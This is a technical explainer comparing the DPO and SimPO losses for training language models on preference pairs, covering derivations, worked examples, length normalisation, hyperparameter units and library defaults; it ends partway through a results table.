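# DPO and SimPO compared: reference models, target margins and overfitting under distribution shift

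## How a language model is trained on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) are loss functions for training a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or a judging program preferred one answer. A loss function expresses the model's performance on a training example as a single number, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was then the usual way to fit chat models to people's preferences. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) removed the reference model, a frozen model against which DPO measures change, and added a fixed target margin between the two answers. They reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on one chat benchmark and up to 7.5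 on another.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps: if an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the answer has probability 0.02. Products of hundreds of such numbers are too small to handle, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

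log π(y|x) = sum over the tokens of y of log π(token | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π, called the policy, is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers. The three-token answer has a log-probability of about −3.9. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability per token.

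Developers start from a model that has learned to predict large amounts of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model prompts with good answers and raises the log-probability of those answers. Someone has to supply the good answers, and the training data contain no examples of worse ones. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. A preference pair records such a comparison as a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winning, l for losing). The judge can also be a language model, as in UltraFeedback, a dataset used throughout this literature, whose scores come from GPT-4. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) uses a version with about 64,000 pairs.

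### The Bradley-Terry model and reinforcement learning

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some account of how they arise. Nearly all of this work uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

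P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, and 0.02 when it is higher by 4. The loss keeps falling as the difference grows but never reaches zero.

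The model puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, as if all annotators had the same preferences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption biases the result towards the majority when annotators' preferences differ.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a separate network, the reward model. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

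average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where π_θ is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model that training starts from. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy moves away. The number β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The cost of RLHF lies in its machinery, since the policy has to write new answers all through training and a second network has to score them.

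### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO removes the separate reward model by way of some algebra. Take one prompt, and suppose for the moment that the reward is known. Written out in full, the RLHF objective is the average over the policy's answers of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm. The task is then to minimise the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That divisor looks like a probability distribution, but it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs this:

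π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

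For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 2.15, so the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.5, the penalty is weaker, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

For a real prompt Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is too expensive to estimate well. Earlier researchers already knew the formula for π_opt, and Z(x) made it hard to use. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

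r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards include the term β log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. In the small case with β = 1, the log-ratios of the second and third answers are 0.23 and 1.23, which differ by 1, the true difference in reward.

The last step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π_opt and fits it to the recorded choices. For one pair the DPO loss is

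L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of an answer, and the expression inside the sigmoid is the reward difference. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose that the log-probability of the chosen answer later rises by 5 while that of the rejected answer falls by 5. With β = 0.1 the reward difference is then 1 and the loss 0.31. The loss would be exactly the same if both had fallen, the chosen answer by 5 and the rejected one by 15.

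In a first test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. But DPO's derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent any distribution. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also stress in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that real datasets cover only a tiny part of the possible answers. Researchers dispute how closely DPO matches reinforcement learning in practice.

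### Scoring the trained model

A policy with a low loss ranks the training pairs well but may still write poor answers. Most comparisons of DPO and SimPO use a second language model to judge the quality of the answers.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all of them, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Such judges favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model itself, and its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. They therefore fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the answers and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length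 term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, mostly technical. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered them from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. A Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 judgements into a win rate. The Arena-Hard win rates in the SimPO paper are not corrected for length.

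### Where the pairs come from

In the original DPO method, the reference model writes both answers of every pair, and people then label them. Few developers do this, because public datasets are cheaper. Pairs written by other models are off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy pairs as those written by the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Fully online training samples new pairs throughout, so it needs a judge to compare the answers during training. Developers often compromise by sampling one batch before training starts, sometimes mixing it with off-policy data.

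Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in two setups. Their "Base" models learned from the existing UltraFeedback answers. For the "Instruct" models, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had each model write five answers per prompt. PairRM, a small ranking model, scored the five answers, and the best and worst became the pair. They call this setup closer to on-policy rather than fully on-policy, because the answers are written before training and the model changes during it.

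On-policy pairs are not always the better choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on each kind of pair and labelled both kinds with PairRM, so that the standard of preference stayed the same. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round were:

| Model | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
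|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Zephyr's result changed in the second round. After one round on off-policy pairs, training on its own answers added 12.5 points, while training on more off-policy pairs added 3.0. Sun and colleagues infer that a model early in its training needs the variety of other models' answers, and that a stronger one gains more from its own high-quality answers. Phi-2's changes are too small to be strong evidence, but the gaps for Llama-3 and Zephyr are large and in opposite directions.

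In a multilingual test in *CroCo* (2026), DPO worked better with on-policy pairs, which come from the model being trained. Training on its own answers improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. Training on answers from another model, aya-3B, improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Poor answers probably don't explain the difference, because aya-3B's answers worked well for training aya-3B itself.

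### Overfitting, overoptimisation and distribution shift

Training on pairs can lead to overfitting or overoptimisation, which are easy to confuse. A policy overfits when it keeps improving on its training pairs but not on held-out pairs from the same source. The usual check is reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher implicit reward. Overoptimisation occurs when the answers the policy writes get worse while the training loss keeps falling or a proxy reward keeps rising. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overfitting to training data that are too narrow and overoptimisation to relying too heavily on an external signal.

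Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation, using RLHF, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and then optimised a policy against the proxy. The policy's gold score rose at first and then fell. DPO has no separate proxy, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they used it for summarisation. Where the KL constraint was loose, quality peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. The policy had not yet been trained on any pair twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

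Overfitting and loss of performance can occur separately. Liu and colleagues report that Zephyr's developers saw their DPO models overfit without performing worse, so they kept the final checkpoint. *ECHO* (2026) reports that the text models generated could collapse while they still ranked held-out pairs accurately. Across its runs, ranking accuracy and an outside judge's verdict had a correlation of −0.78.

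Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, but people may use the model under different conditions. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data as the product of three distributions: one over prompts, one over answers to a prompt, and one over which answer the judge prefers. Each of these distributions can differ between training and use.

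Rafailov and colleagues tested the simplest kind of distribution shift, new prompts, by giving news articles to policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. DPO's win rate on Reddit was 61%, but the drop doesn't cleanly measure the damage from the shift, because the human summaries in the two datasets also differ.

The distribution of answers can also shift. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset holds two contradictory pairs, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does too. The policy can meet that condition by splitting all its probability equally between A and B, or by putting nearly all of it on C, which no judge has seen, and splitting the rest equally. This example,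 from the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, shows how a policy can come to write answers unlike any in its training pairs without raising the loss. Some treatments of shift leave this possibility out. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows for changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the preferences, but keeps the distribution of answers fixed because the dataset fixes it. The trained policy can still write answers from a different distribution.

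Finally, what people prefer can change while the prompts and answers stay the same. For instance, annotators may have rewarded thorough answers, while the eventual users want a single line. Kim and colleagues add that annotators disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements, and that models used as judges make errors. They simulated this noise by flipping preferences at a fixed rate. If 90% of judges prefer an answer and 20% of preferences are flipped, the answer is preferred in 74% of the training data. Flipping at that rate weakens a preference without reversing it, so it is a milder test than a real change of taste.

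A benchmark score usually reflects all three shifts at once. Meng and colleagues trained their "Instruct" models on UltraFeedback prompts, using answers generated before training and preferences from PairRM. AlpacaEval 2 then tested the models on different instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the answers they wrote after training.

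## The two losses side by side

SimPO and DPO train on the same kind of preference pairs, and both pass a difference between two implicit rewards through the same sigmoid. They differ in how they score an answer. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), measures how far an answer's log-probability has moved from the reference model's. Meng and colleagues replaced it with

r_SimPO(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π_θ(y|x)

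where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. This is β times the average log-probability per token. They also subtracted the target margin γ, a fixed positive number, from the reward difference. The SimPO loss for one pair is therefore

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

When the chosen and rejected answers have equal rewards, the DPO loss is 0.69. The SimPO loss is higher, and it falls to 0.69 only when the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected answer's by γ.

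Meng and colleagues gave two reasons for the new reward. First, DPO has to run the reference model on every training pair, which adds computation. Second, the trained policy generates answers without the reference model, and under DPO an answer's implicit reward can rise while the answer remains improbable under the policy. They wanted training to raise the quantity that guides generation, which they took to be roughly the answer's average log-probability. Beam search, which builds several candidate answers at once and keeps the best, often ranks them by this average.

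SimPO's reward only roughly matches how chat models generate text, because they seldom use beam search. Meng and colleagues sampled each token at random according to its probability for AlpacaEval 2, and took the most likely token at every step for Arena-Hard. Neither method calculates an average over the whole answer. Raising the average for good answers does make their tokens more likely under both methods, so the argument makes SimPO's reward plausible but doesn't show that it is the right one. SimPO also has no counterpart to DPO's derivation from the RLHF objective, and Meng and colleagues list the need for a more rigorous theory among its limitations.

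### A score minus a margin

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the DPO loss also has this form:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ_ref )

γ_ref = β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x)

Meng and colleagues give this version in an appendix. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to treat DPO and SimPO as one loss, −log σ(score − margin), where the score depends only on the policy. DPO's margin is the reference margin γ_ref, which differs from pair to pair and can be negative. Each pair's γ_ref stays constant through training because the reference model is frozen. SimPO's margin, γ, is the same for every pair.

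The reference margin makes DPO more demanding on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 50 higher than the rejected one. DPO's reward difference is then positive only if the policy widens the lead beyond 50. If the reference model instead puts the chosen answer 50 behind, a policy that narrows the deficit to 45 has a positive reward difference, although it still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. SimPO requires the chosen answer's average log-probability to exceed the rejected answer's by the same fixed amount in both cases.

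### One pair under both losses

In a hypothetical pair, the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected answer has 100. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −190 and −82. Partway through training, the policy gives them −180 and −80, so the log-probability has risen by 10 for the chosen answer and by 2 for the rejected one. The policy's average log-probability per token is now −0.9 for the chosen answer and −0.8 for the rejected one.

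| | DPO (β = 0.1) | SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of the chosen answer | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 2 × (−0.9) = −1.8 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected answer | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6 |
| Reward difference | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Value inside the sigmoid | 0.8 | −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 |
| Loss | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| Gradient weight | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a pair influences the policy update. This pair counts as mostly learned under DPO, but SimPO counts it as wrong because the rejected answer's tokens are still more probable on average than the chosen answer's.

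At the start of training, the DPO loss on this pair was 0.69, because the policy equalled the reference model, and the SimPO loss was 1.51. The same change in the policy has since brought the DPO loss almost halfway to zero but lowered the SimPO loss by only 0.05.

Other pairs reverse the order. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens and the policy, before any training, gives the preferred and rejected answers log-probabilities of −70 and −170. DPO starts this pair at a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5, like every other pair. SimPO starts it at a reward difference of 2, a loss of 0.31 and a weight of 0.27, because the policy already ranks the answers correctly by more than the target margin. SimPO therefore trains less on pairs that the SFT model already gets right.

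### The gradients, term by term

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For one pair the gradients are

DPO: −β · d · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) )

SimPO: −β · s · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w| − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) / |y_l| )

where d = σ(−reward difference) and s = σ(γ − reward difference), each with its own loss's reward difference. These are the gradient weights in the worked pair. In both formulas the bracket pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down.

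DPO's weight d depends on how much the policy has changed from the reference model. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls as the policy comes to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. SimPO's weight s depends only on the policy's current probabilities and the margin γ. It is highest for pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher average log-probability per token, and γ raises it for all pairs. If the two averages are equal and γ is 1, s is 0.73.

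The division by length changes the push on each token. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so DPO multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, β · d. In the worked pair that factor is 0.031 for all 300 tokens. The chosen answer has twice as many tokens, so its factors add up to 6.2, against 3.1 for the rejected answer. Under SimPO, each of the 200 chosen tokens gets a factor of 0.0077 and each of the 100 rejected tokens gets 0.0154. Each answer's factors add up to about 1.5. (The optimiser that Meng and colleagues used, Adam, largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so the proportions within each loss matter more than the difference between 0.031 and 0.0077.)

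In DPO, ten times as many tokens contribute to the update from a pair of 500-token answers as from an equally weighted pair of 50-token answers. Meng and colleagues argue that long answers can dominate DPO training for this reason. SimPO gives the two pairs the same total weight across their tokens. The drawback is that each token in a very short answer gets a large update, while a decisive mistake in a long answer gets a small one.

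### What length normalisation does

Long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities, so each loss has to correct for length. In the worked pair, DPO's score before subtracting the reference margin is 0.1 × (−180 + 80) = −10, mostly because the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. Length affects the reference model's log-probabilities almost as much, so the reference margin is −10.8, and subtracting it leaves 0.8. SimPO removes the effect by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens.

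Without dividing by answer length, SimPO would not correct for length differences. A long chosen answer would start with a much lower total log-probability than a short rejected one, and the loss could fall only if the policy made the chosen answer's tokens much more probable. When the chosen answer is the short one, its total is already much higher, so the policy would learn little from the pair. Meng and colleagues found this pattern in the UltraFeedback training data. When the chosen answer was shorter, a model trained without length normalisation gave it a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Ordinary SimPO gave the chosen answer a higher reward whatever the lengths.

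DPO's correction is incomplete. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. The 200-token answer gains 10 and the 100-token answer gains 5, so DPO's reward difference is 0.5 even though the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. Dividing each log-ratio by the answer's length removes this effect:

L = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β / |y_l|) · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

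This loss, length-normalised DPO, keeps the reference model and has no target margin. In the worked pair, the chosen answer has gained 0.05 in log-probability per token and the rejected answer 0.02. With β = 5, the reward difference is 0.15, the loss 0.62 and the weight 0.46. Most of the reward difference under standard DPO on this pair came from the chosen answer's length.

In 2024 Meng and colleagues took length normalisation out of SimPO and put it into DPO. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

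| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Without the division by length, SimPO did worse than DPO on both models. Its answers became repetitive in most cases, and they were 22% to 26% longer in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. For Mistral-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, they were 6% shorter but the score still fell by 13 points, so extra length can't be the whole explanation.

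On Mistral-Base, adding only length normalisation to DPO closed nearly all of its gap to SimPO, which suggests that SimPO's advantage there had little to do with dropping the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change made DPO 5.1 points worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to length bias, which was strong in the preferred answers of the Mistral-Base pairs, while the chosen and rejected answers in the Mistral-Instruct pairs were of similar length. That explains the lack of a gain on Mistral-Instruct, but not a loss of 5 points. Noise in the benchmark is an unlikely cause, because the standard deviations of DPO's and SimPO's win rates in these settings are only 1.0 to 1.4 points. A badly chosen β is a possible cause, because length normalisation changes the units of β.

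SimPO depends heavily on length normalisation, but some similar losses may not. Liao and colleagues propose one that calculates a separate margin for each pair, and they report that it still improves performance without length normalisation.

Length-normalised DPO began as a side experiment in the SimPO paper, and later projects adopted it. The Allen Institute for AI compared it with ordinary DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback for *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of openly documented chat models. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall, and the institute used it again for *Olmo 3* (2025). *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, uses it for eight open models. That paper describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, although the original DPO loss is not.

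A second kind of evidence is the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability, which Meng and colleagues calculated for each trained model on a held-out set. It was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation. The SFT model, before preference training, had a correlation close to SimPO's. These results are consistent with the idea that the reference model partly corrects for length and that dividing by length corrects for it more fully. The correlation does not predict how long a model's own answers will be. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base gave answers 26% longer after SimPO than after DPO, even though DPO had the higher correlation.

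### Reward and likelihood under DPO

In the worked pair, DPO's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer (1.0 against 0.2), but the policy's average log-probability is higher for the rejected one (−0.8 against −0.9). Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and found the same disagreement in almost half of the training pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. They note that concurrent work found existing DPO models ranked answers no better than chance by average log-probability.

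SimPO has no such mismatch by definition, since its reward is the average log-probability multiplied by β. This isn't evidence that SimPO works better, because the mismatch may not harm DPO.

In one respect, DPO's theory predicts this. The best policy under the RLHF objective does not always give higher-reward answers higher probabilities. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, the third answer had the highest reward, but the best policy gave it a lower probability than the second (0.34 against 0.38) because the reference model had made it much less probable, and the penalty for moving away from the reference outweighed the difference in reward. A DPO policy can therefore rank many pairs "wrongly" by likelihood and still be close to the best policy under the RLHF objective.

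The case against DPO is that users receive the policy's answers, not its implicit rewards. If the reference model ranked answers poorly, a policy that has only improved on it may still give bad answers higher probability than good ones. Whether the mismatch matters therefore depends partly on how good the reference model is. SimPO's average log-probability per token is also an imperfect measure of what a model will write. In the worked pair, the whole rejected answer is e^100 times as probable as the whole chosen answer, but the averages differ by only 0.1. Both texts are so improbable that the policy will almost certainly produce neither, but their log-probabilities matter because training on them also changes the probabilities of similar texts.

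### The units of β

Published values of β mostly lie between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO and between 2 and 10 for SimPO. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because DPO's β multiplies a log-ratio summed over the whole answer, which grows with length, while SimPO's multiplies the average log-probability per token.

When two answers both have n tokens, dividing SimPO's per-token β by n gives the whole-answer β that has the same effect on the policy's score. For 200-token answers, SimPO's values of 2 and 10 correspond to 0.01 and 0.05, which are ordinary values for DPO. For 1,000-token answers, they correspond to 0.002 and 0.01. No single conversion works for a whole dataset because answer lengths vary.

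Length-normalised DPO confirms that the larger values of β come from dividing by length. It has a reference model, as DPO does, but *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* both set its β to 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* sets it to 5 for seven of the eight models and 0.5 for the other.

β also means different things in the two losses. In DPO, it comes from the RLHF objective, where it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. SimPO's loss has no such penalty, and its β sets how steeply the loss responds to the gap between the two average log-probabilities. Together with γ, it also sets the target size of that gap.

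### The ratio γ/β

SimPO's gradient weight is exactly 0.5 when the reward difference equals γ. The reward difference is β times the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, so the weight is 0.5 when that gap is γ/β. This ratio is the target margin in log-probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it is 0.5, so the typical token of the chosen answer (by geometric mean) has to be e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable as the typical token of the rejected answer. In the worked pair, the gap is −0.1, so it would have to grow by 0.6 to reach the target.

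Meng and colleagues used the following settings. The last row covers a later version of Llama-3-Instruct, for which a stronger reward model labelled the preference pairs.

| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Required probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
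| Llama-3-Instruct, later version | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The largest γ in the table, 3.0, goes with the second-smallest gap per token, so γ is hard to interpret without β. A higher β also makes a pair's weight fall faster once the pair has passed its target. When the gap exceeds the target by 0.1, the weight is 0.45 with β = 2 and 0.27 with β = 10. In a later experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests four combinations of β and γ, from (2, 1.0) to (10, 3.0), all with a γ/β ratio of 0.3 or 0.5.

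Changing β alone also changes the margin. With γ fixed at 1, raising β from 2 to 10 cuts the required gap per token from 0.5 to 0.1. Liao and colleagues leave out this effect when they argue that γ is the setting to adjust because β only rescales the gradient and changes the steepness of the sigmoid, without moving the points where training settles.

### How training libraries define the margin

Most training libraries take γ as a parameter, but some scripts take γ/β, so the same number means different things in the two. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library, takes γ. For the SimPO paper's setting, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives β = 2.5 and γ = 1.375, with a comment that γ comes from a ratio of 0.55. The library torchtune also takes γ, and PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.SimPOLoss* lists defaults of β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a ratio of 0.25. Another library, Swift, defaults to β = 2 and γ =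 1, a ratio of 0.5.

The SimPO paper's training script takes the ratio γ/β instead of γ. The example configuration in *Simpo Training*, Nous Research's guide to the script, sets β to 2 and gamma_beta_ratio to 0.5, so γ is 1. Copying the 0.5 into torchtune as γ halves the intended margin.

Keeping TRL's default values can cause a larger error. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* documentation, which covers SimPO, lists defaults of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 in version 0.25.0. That β suits the trainer's original loss, which sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. A user who switches the loss to SimPO and leaves both values alone gets a γ/β ratio of 5, so the typical chosen token has to be about 148 times as probable as the typical rejected one. Almost no pair of fluent answers can meet that target, so nearly every pair keeps a gradient weight of about 0.62, whether or not the policy ranks it correctly.

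The same trainer adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answer unless the user sets its weight, cpo_alpha, to zero. Swift has the same default. A run that keeps this term combines SimPO with supervised fine-tuning, so its results don't belong in a comparison of DPO with plain SimPO.

Length-normalised DPO has a similar trap. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists this loss in TRL as sigmoid_norm, with the same default β of 0.1 as every other loss in that trainer. This value is normal for ordinary DPO but a fiftieth of the 5 that developers use with length normalisation.

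### Time and memory

On eight H100 graphics processors, with Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard implementation of DPO and used about 10% less peak memory per processor. The savings are modest because running the reference model takes less computation and memory than training the policy. The reference model only has to calculate log-probabilities, which takes one forward pass. The policy needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. By that estimate, the reference model accounts for about a quarter of DPO's computation. Its parameters take up memory, but it needs no gradients or optimiser data.

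Liao and colleagues measured similar time savings on four A800 processors, where SimPO took 6.17 hours and DPO nearly 8. They found a larger difference in memory. SimPO's usage peaked at around 62% of the available memory, while DPO and two of its variants reached up to 82%.

Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if developers ran the reference model separately from training, though they say this isn't standard practice. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can calculate its log-probabilities for a fixed set of pairs once and store them. Hugging Face now offers this as an option in TRL, but it is off by default and doesn't work with streamed datasets. With the option on, the reference model no longer has to stay in memory. It still has to process every pair once, but a developer who trains for several passes over the data, or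 tries several values of β on the same pairs, can reuse the stored log-probabilities.

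## What the reference model does and which one to use

In DPO, the reference model sets the point from which the loss measures change, and this affects where training ends up. The formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective shows how. Taking logarithms, and subtracting the rejected answer's line from the chosen answer's, gives

G_opt = G_ref + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

A model's log-probability gap G is its log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The reference margin γ_ref is β times the reference model's gap, G_ref. The best policy's gap is the true reward difference divided by β, plus G_ref.

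In the earlier three-answer example, the third answer had a higher reward than the second. With β = 1, the best policy still left it slightly less probable, because the gap between them rose only from −1.1 to −0.1. With β = 0.5, the gap rises to 0.9 and the third answer becomes more probable than the second. A poor reference model therefore does more damage when β is large.

### How tightly to hold the policy

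In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested several values of β on mistral-7b, the SFT model from which Zephyr was trained, and tulu-2-7b, which is based on Llama 2. Both models have 7 billion parameters. They trained each for three passes over UltraFeedback and chose checkpoints by their loss on held-out pairs. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the reward accuracy, and the likelihood accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the whole chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

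| β | mistral-7b: win rate | Reward accuracy | Likelihood accuracy | tulu-2-7b: win rate | Reward accuracy | Likelihood accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 0.435 | 8.50 | – | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.718 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.773 | 0.462 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.778 | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.746 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.766 | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
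| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.766 | 0.704 | degenerate text | 0.750 | 0.680 |

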